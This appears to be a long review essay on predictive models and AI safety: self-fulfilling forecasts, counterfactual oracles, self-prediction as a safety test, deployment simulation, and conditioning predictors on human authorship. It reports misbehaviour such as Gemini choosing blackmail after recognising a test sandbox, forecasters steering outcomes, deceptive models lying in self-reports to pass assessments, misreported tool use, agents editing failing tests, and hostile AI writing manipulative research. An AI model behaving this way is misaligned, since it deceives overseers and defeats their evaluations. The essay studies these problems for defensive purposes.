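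*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that lacks the information to identify who wrote a research paper. It guesses "Maxwell", and once that guess is in its context, it assigns a higher probability to Maxwell being the author. More training data of the same kind would not correct this, because people who named an author in that data usually had some grounds for it.

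They also describe a related error, in which a model chooses an action based on what others would do next instead of what it would do itself. In a card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, because only a quarter of those who started with a diamond went on to choose two more. A model trained on these players and conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always have chosen two more diamonds if it had started with one.

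Training a model on its own play can correct both errors. If the card-playing model repeatedly learns from its own wins, its share of opening diamonds rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues tested the error about evidence with a padlock game, in which expert players knew a code that the model could only partly learn. A small model trained on the experts' games was far too confident that its own attempts would succeed. Further training on its own games reduced the KL divergence between its predictions and the true chance of success from 1.39 to 0.18. Its predictions became more realistic, although it opened the lock about as often as before.

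### Actions as predictions

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 essay, argues that a language model's actions are themselves predictions. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to come true when the predictor holds it. "I will pick up the glass" is an action if believing it reliably leads to picking up the glass. A goal is an outcome that the predictor expects and that depends on its actions, such as no longer being thirsty. "The sun will rise" is not a goal, because the sun rises whatever the predictor does.

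Defining an action as a self-fulfilling belief looks too broad, since a newspaper's forecast of a bank run would also qualify. The essay's appendix therefore counts as actions only the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs through which all the predictor's other beliefs affect the world. It leaves open how to treat long-term goals, since an athlete may work towards an Olympic medal for years without expecting to win one.

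The essay's main example is a Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often recognised that a test scenario was artificial, and when it thought it was being evaluated, it still behaved unethically about 25% of the time. It was more likely to do so if it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation, and it avoided the unethical option if it suspected a trap. In one case it wrote that it was in a "clear AI safety sandbox" with blackmail material available, and that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". The essay's explanation is that Gemini worked out what kind of story it was in and continued it.

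But a model that tends to do what the experimenter seems to want would also respond differently to a puzzle than to a trap, and so would one that treats blackmail as harmless in a simulation. To separate these explanations, researchers could make blackmail a less natural ending to the story without changing what the experimenter seems to want. If the essay is right, the model should then blackmail less often.

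### From proofs to language models

The result about scoring rules applies to a forecaster that compares possible forecasts by their expected scores, accounting for the effect of publishing each one. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) produced this behaviour in small networks by rewarding them for their influence on a simulated user's decisions. This shows that a network can learn to steer outcomes for a better score, but it doesn't show that language models do so.

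There is more direct evidence that a language model's earlier statements affect its later ones. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' statements about going along with a group matched their behaviour only within the same conversation. Self-fulfilling statements would produce this pattern, although the models were stating intentions rather than making forecasts. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models have extra confidence in their own replies. This resembles the Maxwell example, but post-training may simply have taught the models that their replies are usually right.

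### An answer that nobody reads

A forecast can't influence events if nobody sees it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) applies this idea to oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. In its "counterfactual oracle" design, the system usually shuts down with a reward of zero before people read its answer. Occasionally, a random event hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process scores it once the outcome is known. Only hidden answers earn a reward, so the best answer is an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it.

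This removes the incentive to manipulate readers, but the forecast may be wrong once people read it. Suppose the event in the earlier example has a 40% chance when nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle answers 40%, but publishing that answer raises the chance to 50%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same problem when they trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones.

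When a prediction is a warning, its influence on the outcome is an advantage. Someone who asks whether a dam will fail wants to know whether it will fail if nobody acts, and if the answer is yes, hopes to prevent the failure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) likewise argues that forecasts of risks should be self-defeating.

The design also has practical limits. The system learns only from hidden answers, and someone has to make sure the outcome can be measured without anyone reading them. For example, a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden. The user also cannot ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

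When a model is asked in a separate conversation to predict its own behaviour, the forecast describes a model that has not seen it. This is what the developer needs only if the deployed model won't see the forecast either.

### Training on the past

Another remedy is to train only on events that have already happened. A new forecast can't change a recorded outcome, so steering events brings no reward. A commenter on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* similarly argues that ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its error without accounting for how its predictions affect the world.

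Retraining on new outcomes can lead to honest forecasts. In the first example, a forecaster who starts at 0% and always adopts the latest observed frequency moves to 30%, 45%, 52.5% and so on towards 60%. But the process can lead to a good or a bad fixed point, depending on the first forecast. In the bank-run example, starting at 50% leads to 10%, and starting at 70% leads to 90%.

Hudson points out that steering could also develop if a model searches for the forecast with the best expected score, or if it behaves differently once it is deployed and recognises that it can influence outcomes. Competition between models could also produce steering. Suppose a company tests several forecasters on live events and keeps the one with the lowest Brier loss. In the earlier example, a forecaster who always says 100% has a loss 0.20 to 0.24 lower than an honest one, so the company keeps the one that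 distorts the outcome, even if nobody designed it to do so.

### Consequence-blindness

A consequence-blind predictor does not take the effects of its predictions into account. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that language-model training is consequence-blind as long as the model's actions do not affect the training data. That condition fails when the data includes text written by AI. Training a model on its own output, the remedy that worked in the padlock game, therefore removes one of the conditions that make pre-training safe in this respect.

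Consequence-blind training may still produce a model that is not consequence-blind. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* says that a predictor that ignores all the consequences of its predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to design training to make it more likely. Such a predictor would also have to ignore what its prediction reveals about things the prediction doesn't cause, such as the predictions of identical copies. The post considers counterfactual oracles safer to the extent that they produce this blindness. Consequence-invariant training, discussed later, is one attempt to produce it.

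Consequence-blindness removes the motive to steer, but not the influence. A blind forecaster's report can still start a bank run.

### Competition between forecasters

If a forecast influences events only through a decision, the decision-maker can ask for a separate forecast for each option. Suppose a product launch has a 50% chance of success in spring and 25% in autumn. The company chooses the season with the better forecast and scores the forecaster only on that season. An honest forecaster has an expected log loss of 0.69. A forecaster who falsely gives spring a 20% chance gets the company to choose autumn, when the outcome is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.56. Hudson uses these probabilities in an example taken from Othman and Sandholm, who proved that, with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such misreporting.

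Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each on how much better it does than the others. Suppose the company believes the more favourable of two forecasts for each season. If one forecaster says 20% for spring and the other honestly says 50%, the company chooses spring, and the dishonest forecaster's loss is 0.92 against the other's 0.69. If both say 20%, the company chooses autumn and neither gains, but either could have gained by being honest. A forecaster gets no advantage from making the outcome more predictable, because that improves both scores equally. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium the company chooses the better option and gets honest forecasts about it. He also proves that only this kind of zero-sum scoring achieves this without favouring particular outcomes.

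In Hudson's experiments, a simulated user chose among eight actions. Networks trained without competition became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all eight, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Competition between two differing forecasts from the same network also removed learned steering faster and more completely than training without influence did.

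The proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information. If one has more information about autumn launches than its rival, it expects to win by more if the company launches in autumn, so it may still try to steer the company towards that choice. The options also have to be specific. A forecaster asked only about restaurants can still influence which meal the user orders.

Zero-sum scoring does not extend to a model that predicts its own behaviour, because the proofs assume that forecasts affect outcomes only through the user's choice. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 100% to its refusing a request, and a rival assigns 70%. The model can then refuse, which gives it a Brier loss of 0 against the rival's 0.09.

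## Should developers use self-prediction as a safety test?

A developer who uses self-prediction as a safety test asks a model before release what it would do in a risky situation, and uses the answer to help decide how to test, restrict or release it. Blandfort and Pawar found near-zero correlations between self-reports and behaviour, which is a strong reason not to rely on the answer alone. It may still be worth asking, because the question takes almost no effort, far less than some of the alternatives.

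### The case for asking

Long tasks that involve tools or several people are expensive to build as tests, and a model's behaviour in them is hard to measure accurately. Blandfort and Pawar expect such testing to get harder as models act more autonomously. Asking a model what it would do in the same task takes seconds. Developers can also ask about situations that nobody could responsibly stage, such as a power failure at a working hospital where an AI agent controls the backup systems.

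A model's predictions about its own behaviour can help a developer decide what to test. Suppose there are 500 possible situations, 50 of them risky, and the developer can build tests for only 20. A random choice would include 2 risky situations on average. If a quarter of the 20 situations the model ranks as riskiest are in fact risky, the developer finds 5. The predictions can be useful even if they are all far too low, as long as their order is better than chance.

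Developers can also learn from a model's wrong predictions about itself. Suppose a model predicts that it will never delete files without permission, and then does so in 8% of test runs. The developer can show the model a record of one of these runs in a new conversation and ask whether it had permission. If the model answers yes, it probably interprets the rule differently from the developer, and the rule should be made clearer. If it answers no, it can recognise the violation but did not predict it, which calls for more training or a technical block on deletions.

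Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model, includes self-prediction in a list of "broadly safe" behaviours. Claude should aim to be consistent and try to predict its own behaviour accurately when asked. The list also includes behaving the same way whether or not Claude thinks it is being tested. Otherwise, a prediction that proved right in a test might still be wrong in deployment. But Anthropic only asks Claude to try to predict itself accurately, which isn't evidence that it can. Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be unsure whether its introspective reports reflect what is happening inside it.

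### Objections and replies

A model may predict its own behaviour incorrectly. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) describes simple cases in which even frontier models did so. In one, adding a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10. Both models predicted that the addition would not change their answer. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would use certain built-in functions, but only one of its five solutions did.

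One reply is that developers can train models to predict themselves better. Zeng and colleagues rewarded open models from three families for accurate self-predictions. The models' predictions improved overall relative to a simple rule that uses only a model's average behaviour, and some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training. But the researchers doubt that the gains consistently come from introspection. If they don't, another model could learn to make the same forecasts, and it would be less likely to bias them in the first model's favour.

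The model may also answer as its training taught it to. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on documents like its constitution, so Claude could answer questions about its conduct by recalling the behaviour described there. A developer can reduce this problem by asking about AI agents in general, or by asking which of two situations is riskier. But the answers then describe AI assistants in general, and the model may still refuse to answer. Blandfort and Pawar report that Claude Sonnet 5 refused a question about its record of misusing tools when step-by-step reasoning was off, but answered it when reasoning was on.

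The most serious objection to using self-prediction as a safety test is that a model may have a reason to mislead. A denial is weak evidence if unsafe models usually give it too, but an admission can still be informative. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage the developer's work. If 20% of models that would commit sabotage admit it, and 2% of harmless models wrongly predict that they would, an admission raises the probability to 53%. But if every model that would commit sabotage conceals it, the only predictions of sabotage come from harmless models.

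Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also argues that passing an alignment assessment is evidence of safety only if the assessment would reliably detect a misaligned model, which requires that the model cannot evade it. Self-prediction tests are unusually easy to evade because a misaligned model only has to give one false answer, whereas passing a behavioural test requires it to recognise the test and behave well throughout.

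Checking forecasts against behaviour would expose a model that lies indiscriminately. But a more capable deceiver could predict its behaviour accurately wherever developers can check and lie only about situations that nobody can stage, where self-prediction was supposed to help most. Hubinger and colleagues also advise against asking very powerful predictors to predict AI systems at all, because the predicted system might be dangerous.

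### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), forecasts a model's behaviour without asking the model about it. The researchers take conversations users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. AI graders then check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of tools. The share of replies with a given problem is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. An automated audit also looks for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

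The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers removed identifying information and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those uses.

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the revised forecasts. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

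Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's headline result is that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%). A set of deliberately difficult prompts that OpenAI already used for safety testing correctly predicted 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

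The simulation predicted the size of a change less reliably. For example, extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 cases per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the simulation predicted a rise to only 1.3. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or about 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

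Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these categories, but the comparison favours the simulation because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed a lot. Developers also can't know in advance which categories will change that much.

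Many of the errors may be fixable. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, the rates still differed from those in real use, so the simulation did not faithfully reproduce ChatGPT's normal conditions. They estimate that with a perfect reproduction, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulation was still realistic enough that GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all conventional tests.

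Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. A third model was shown real and simulated versions of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original task, the code files, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

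Outside researchers can use the method with public data, though less accurately. Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were within a factor of about 3 of the rates in real use. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most relevant to agents as for the others, probably because WildChat is mostly short chats.

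The method cannot replace tests for rare or unprecedented failures. In OpenAI's experiments, it could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also contain few of the requests that people will make once a model has new abilities.

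### Forecasts from internal activity and small samples

Developers can also predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity, without relying on anything it writes. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, did this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on this activity. They recorded the activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, after it had read a prompt but before it began its answer, and trained a probe to predict what the model would do next, such as refuse the request.

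The probe makes a prediction only when its confidence is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using separate examples, so that at least 90% of the predictions above it were correct. On a mix of harmful and harmless requests, the probe made a prediction for 83% of the prompts, and over 90% of those predictions were correct. On one set of answerable and unanswerable questions, it made a prediction for only 15%. Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to train the probe.

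A false denial would not affect such a probe's prediction, but the developer needs access to the model's internal activity and examples of the behaviour to train on. If a model has never committed blackmail in a test, the developer has no examples for training a probe to predict it. The 90% accuracy is also guaranteed only for prompts like those used to set the confidence level. Ashok and May found that the probes did worse when the model's output was longer and could not predict whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong. The probes therefore seem better suited to predicting refusals and other simple behaviours than to predicting what an agent will do over several hours.

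Another approach is to observe a few decisions and extrapolate. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, collected over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in games of cooperation and competition. Their method used a model's decisions in 5 to 10 "calibration" scenarios to forecast its behaviour in others, with an average R² of 0.51 and a maximum of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families, which shows why a general description of AI agents can fail. But the games had a clear structure, and real deployments may not be as predictable from so few examples.

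A developer can also predict what a model will do by asking it about the world. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a model's answers to questions about probabilities to estimate an underlying belief, then predicts the model's decisions from that belief. More capable models more closely followed a rule of acting whenever the belief passed a fixed threshold, which makes them easier to predict this way. A model may also have less reason to give a flattering answer when asked how likely a file is to be a duplicate than when asked whether it would delete the file without permission.

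For rare failures, a model's probabilities contain more information than its choices. A model might give a harmful option a probability of 1% under most instructions and 30% under a few, without ever choosing it in a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses such probabilities to forecast whether misaligned choices will appear in a larger deployment when none appeared in testing. It tests the method on 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to long tasks.

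All of these methods need some observations of the model, so they are least reliable in situations unlike any the developer has observed. Self-prediction doesn't need such observations, but neither does asking about AI agents in general or asking a different model. Blandfort and Pawar suggest using the measured behaviour of a similar model instead of the general question. Williams and colleagues' results support this, since the previous model's rates were hard to improve on. Adding self-predictions to other models' measured behaviour may not help much, because when Blandfort and Pawar combined the two, the result on each test was only about as good as the better one alone.

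### A protocol

A developer who wants to use self-prediction can test whether it adds anything:

1. Define the behaviour, choose at least 20 situations in which it could occur, and decide in advance which results would lead to which actions.
2. Show the model the exact start of each situation and ask how often it would show the behaviour in 100 attempts. In separate conversations, ask the same question about capable AI agents in general. Ask a second model the general question too, and look up the previous model's measured rates.
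3. Record all the forecasts with a date, and keep them where the model can't read them.
4. Run each situation many times in fresh conversations and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
5. Compare the forecasts with the measured rates, both for their average error and for whether they identify the riskiest situations.
6. Repeat the whole procedure after any further training, and never reward the model for a reassuring forecast.

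If an AI system does the grading in step 4, people should check a sample of the grades. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. An AI grader could therefore make self-predictions look more accurate than they are.

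For example, a coding agent might edit a failing test instead of fixing the code. The table gives invented results for four of the situations.

| Situation | Model's forecast for itself | Its forecast for AI agents in general | Previous model's measured rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 0% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Deadline in one hour | 2% | 15% | 8% | 10% |
| The test looks wrong | 5% | 30% | 25% | 45% |
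| Nobody will review the code | 0% | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Average error | 15 points | 8 points | 7 points | |

All three forecasts identify the riskiest situation, but the model's forecast for itself has the largest error. If the other situations show the same pattern, the developer has no reason to use the self-forecast. The developer should instead use the previous model's rates where they exist and the general question elsewhere. The developer should also find out why the agent edits tests that look wrong so much more often than any forecast predicted.

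If the model's forecasts of its own behaviour had been the most accurate, they would deserve some weight in similar situations that are too long or expensive to test. The developer could judge how much to trust them by running the comparison on tasks of 10, 40 and 160 steps. If the model's forecasts are no longer the most accurate at 160 steps, the developer has no reason to expect them to be at 1,000.

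Self-predictions could help developers decide which tests to build next, which actions should require human approval, and what a monitoring system should look for. If a model predicts that it would misuse a permission, the developer can withhold the permission until tests show otherwise. A model's denial that it would misuse a permission should not be a reason to cancel a test, remove a safeguard or release the model, since a deceptive model would give the same answer. For situations that nobody can test, the developer needs to limit the model's access enough to prevent serious harm even if the prediction is wrong.

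## Is it safe to ask a predictor for work better than people can do?

A developer may want a powerful model to do useful work as well as forecast events or behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues propose describing a situation in which capable people would do the work and having the model predict what they would produce. The prompt might show a team starting a research project on AI safety, followed by the title of the report it published a year later. To write the report, the model has to predict the result of a year's research. An earlier post, *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, credits the strategy to a writer known as Janus.

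A modest request would be for the work one researcher would produce when well rested and in a good mood. People's best and worst days differ so much that even a long run of good days would be valuable. The most ambitious request would be for what a group of highly capable people could achieve in, say, five years under perfect conditions. There is no reason to expect a model trained only to imitate particular people to exceed them, but a predictor might predict the work of people more capable than any in its training data.

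### Why not build an agent?

An agent chooses outputs for their effects, so a capable agent with the wrong goal might seek power. A pure predictor would write a power-seeking plan only if it were predicting someone who would write one. Hubinger and colleagues think it is fairly safe to predict text written by people, even unusual people.

They also argue that it is easier to train a model to predict than to pursue other aims. Their main worry about other aims is deception, in which a model with a different goal behaves well during training only so that it can pursue that goal later. Training may favour whichever successful model is simplest to specify. Honest and deceptive models both need detailed knowledge of the world, so which is simpler depends on how much more it takes to specify their goals.

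"Satisfy human preferences" is a complex goal to specify, because the model has to pick out those preferences from everything else it knows. A deceptive model could have a much simpler goal and work out what its developers want to see, so a bias towards simplicity might favour deception. "Predict the next token" is already about as simple as a goal can be, so a deceptive model's goal would be little or no simpler.

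Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. A predictor also needs a rule for what counts as its data in unfamiliar circumstances, and that rule might be more complex than a deceptive goal. There is also no real report to compare with an imaginary team's, so a deceptive model could write almost anything. They therefore claim only that this is the easiest version of the problem they know of, and they want tools for inspecting a model's internals to confirm that it is a predictor.

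### When the likeliest author is an AI

Even a perfect predictor might predict a computer's work instead of a person's. An exceptionally strong game of chess was evidence of exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. The same could happen with research. Khaitan and colleagues used an AI system to settle nine open conjectures in 2026, so a proof of such a conjecture is now weaker evidence of a human author.

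Hubinger and colleagues saw an early sign of this in a version of GPT-3.5. Given the title "The future of AI", the model wrote a bland article. When they added "This article was written by" after the article, the model continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly after the title, it continued with "Sophia". Post-training may have biased the model towards describing itself as an AI, so this is weak evidence about what a base model would predict.

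Suppose a user asks for a full solution to a hard safety problem. The model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to people producing it in the time allowed, and 1 in 100,000 to a hostile AI existing and supplying a document that looks like one. The AI then accounts for

0.00001 / (0.0001 + 0.00001) ≈ 9%

of the cases in which the document appears. If the user asks for something harder, the human probability falls but the AI's need not.

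| Probability that people produce the work | Share of cases in which a hostile AI wrote it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |

A hostile AI might write such a document because it expects people elsewhere to run this kind of prediction and act on the result. The AI doesn't have to exist or appear in the training data, as long as the model gives some probability to its existence and predicts what it would write. The prediction would be imperfect, but Hubinger and colleagues compare it to advice from a human researcher doing their best to act as a hostile superintelligence would. People shouldn't trust that advice, even though it comes from a human.

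The table assumes that the AI can satisfy any request equally well. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) makes this assumption explicitly, giving a probability of about 1 that the AI anticipates what the user will ask for and arranges events to match. Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, commented on the post that a great deal depends on this assumption. If the AI in the last row would produce the requested document only 1% of the time, its share would fall from 91% to 9%.

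A predicted solution could also be an honest mistake. Suppose people have a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing a convincing but wrong solution, and the other probabilities are as in the second row. About 90% of the predicted solutions would then be mistaken, 9% genuine and 1% hostile. The user would need a way to recognise the genuine ones even if no hostile AI existed.

The percentages also describe an ideal predictor, and a real model might assign a hostile AI a much higher or lower probability than Bayes' rule would.

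### Premises in which AI has stalled

The user could add a premise that makes powerful AI less likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a disaster that destroys chip factories, a loss of interest in AI, a catastrophic solar flare, or even a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. The war would be hypothetical, but people in the real world could apply the research that the model predicts the survivors would write.

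Such a premise guards against AI systems that someone might build during the predicted period, but not against one that already exists, because a capable enough AI could fake both the news of the disaster and the research. The premise also makes the honest explanation less probable.

Suppose a user asks for ten years of research. People would produce it with probability 1 in 10,000. An existing hostile AI would supply it with probability 1 in 100,000, and a hostile AI built during the ten years would do so with probability 1 in 1,000. With no added premise, hostile AIs account for about 91% of the cases in which the research appears. Adding the premise that a solar flare stops all AI development rules out AIs built during the ten years, but the human explanation then requires both the flare and the research.

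| Probability of the flare | Flare and human research | Existing hostile AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

A flare with a probability of 1 in 100 leaves the user no better off. If the premise and the work together are less probable than a hostile AI already existing, the model will predict the AI more often than not. To keep the AI's share of predictions below 1% in this example, the premise and the work together need a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

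The AI's share depends on the model's probabilities, not the user's. If the user thinks the flare has a 1 in 10 chance but the model assigns it 1 in 1,000, the AI's share is 99% instead of the 50% the user would expect. For future events, the user could ask for the model's probability first, but doing so is harder for an altered version of the present. Uncertainty about what other laboratories have built could also raise the floor considerably by the time a predictor this capable exists.

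This limits the earlier advice to add observations until a scenario no longer looks like fiction. Details that would almost certainly accompany genuine work, such as reviews by other researchers, barely lower the probability that people did the work. An unrelated detail with a probability of 1 in 10 makes that explanation ten times less probable, but the hostile AI can supply the detail itself. Lucassen and Hubinger therefore recommend the broadest premise that would still lead to the desired work.

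### Lowering the floor

Asking a model to predict the past could lower the probability it gives to a hostile superintelligence existing. A model trained only on text up to 2005, for example, might put that probability at 1 in a billion. If it gave a probability of 1 in a million to a human producing the requested work, the risk of it predicting a superintelligence's work instead would be only about 0.1%. ChronoGPT shows that developers can train models on text up to a chosen year, but such a model has less data to learn from and knows nothing about later research.

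A developer could instead train on all the available text and ask about an altered past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. But text from 2022 shows that there was no such war. A model trained on that text might treat reports of the war as fiction, or as records that an AI has manipulated.

Even when asked to predict the past, the model might give some probability to its data coming from a simulation, whose operators could make anything happen next. No observation can rule this out, because a simulation could contain the same observation, so this possibility sets a second lower limit on the risk. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that prompts or ordinary training can solve this, and expect developers would have to inspect how the model represents the source of its data.

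Removing AI-written text from the training data might teach the model that its data never includes such text, even in a world with AI systems. The filter would have to be nearly perfect, because any AI text that gets through is evidence to the contrary. It is also hard to control what a model learns from the absence of something. And a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wants, in which case the text would still have a human author.

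Developers could also filter out text that makes hostile AI seem likely, but Lucassen and Hubinger note that this would reduce the model's abilities. A user could give the model a premise in which everyone builds AI by a safer method, so that any AI author is more likely to be friendly. But the user has to know which method is safer, and could then use it to build an AI directly. Hubinger and colleagues regard this premise mainly as a fallback in case the others fail to exclude AI authors.

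### Dividing the work and asking for less

Predicting over a shorter period leaves less time for anyone to build a hostile AI, but people are also less likely to finish a year's research in a month. The user can avoid this problem by dividing the work into parts that separate teams could each plausibly finish. Suppose a task has three independent parts, and people have a 1 in 100 chance of completing each part, so a 1 in a million chance of completing all three. If the chance that a hostile AI produces the output is 1 in 100,000 for each prediction, the risk that a given part came from the AI is about 0.1%. The risk across the three parts is about 0.3%, compared with 91% if the user asks for the whole task at once.

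This works only if the user runs the predictions separately and combines the results outside the model. If each prompt includes the earlier answers, the last scenario again contains a 1-in-a-million event. Some research can't be divided this way because each step depends on the one before.

Running more predictions also adds risk if the risks are independent. If each prediction has a 0.1% chance of coming from a hostile AI, about one in every thousand will. The risks are not independent if the model already assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to such an AI existing and only the user is unsure which. In that case, either all the predictions are at risk or none are, so running more adds little risk.

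The most dependable remedy is to ask for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the developer try increasingly improbable requests, from an ordinary researcher's work to the best that any group could do, and stop as soon as the results no longer improve. If a model can't solve the full problem, asking for a full solution adds risk without improving the answer.

The method therefore can't safely provide work beyond what any conceivable group of people could do, because a predictor asked for such work will almost certainly predict that an AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues accept this limit and hope that work just below it would help researchers make the next generation of models safe. They see little promise in trying to make superhuman answers harmless by accepting only proofs that a computer can check, because few useful tasks have answers in that form and people might still read something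 manipulative in the proofs.

Why take any of this risk instead of having real people do the work? Lucassen and Hubinger compare the two. Let c be the chance that a plan succeeds in reality, and n the probability the model gives to a world without a hostile AI. If the user conditions on the plan succeeding, the chance that the success is genuine is

nc / (nc + 1 − n)

With c = 10% and n = 90%, this is about 47%, far better than the 10% chance of carrying out the plan successfully. With n = 40%, it is only about 6%. But the comparison treats every failure as equally bad. It suits a plan whose failure would be catastrophic anyway, and is much less favourable for ordinary research, where a failed attempt loses a year but a hostile document could do serious harm.

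### Why not predict an AI on purpose?

A user who wants superhuman work could ask the model to predict a superhuman AI, but this request gives up on getting a human author and leaves the model to guess what the AI is like. Hubinger and colleagues call it "highly unsafe" to have a predictor predict itself or another AI system, because the predicted system may not be safe. They apply this warning even to the usual chatbot format, in which the model continues a dialogue after the label "AI:".

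Having a model predict itself may not be safer, even though the model is only a predictor, because whatever it outputs is a correct prediction of its own output. Accuracy therefore no longer constrains what it writes. The model may also predict other predictors, which predict further systems, until the chain ends with an AI that has its own goals. Self-fulfilling predictions also become harder to rule out, because other AI systems may anticipate the forecast and act on it even if no person reads it.

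Even if developers use only safe prompts, the model could still be dangerous when other people use it. Someone at the same company might ask about share prices in the year they plan to retire, or about their great-grandchildren, and get text from a future that the model predicts hostile AI will control.

### Models trained to be AI assistants

Today's assistants already depart from the proposal, because developers train them to speak as AIs. A model that strictly predicted people would claim to be human, which would mislead users. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having the model predict a person who is pretending to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answer. Both approaches add unusual conditions to the scenario, which carry the risks already described.

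Post-training may also turn the model into something other than a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but unproven that reinforcement learning from human feedback only conditions the original model. Training might instead repurpose the machinery the model used to predict goal-directed people, so that the model chooses its own outputs with it. A premise about human researchers would not make such a model safe, because the model would pursue its own goal in that scenario too. Even if the model remains a predictor, rewarding helpfulness could lead it to predict either a helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful, since both would earn the reward.

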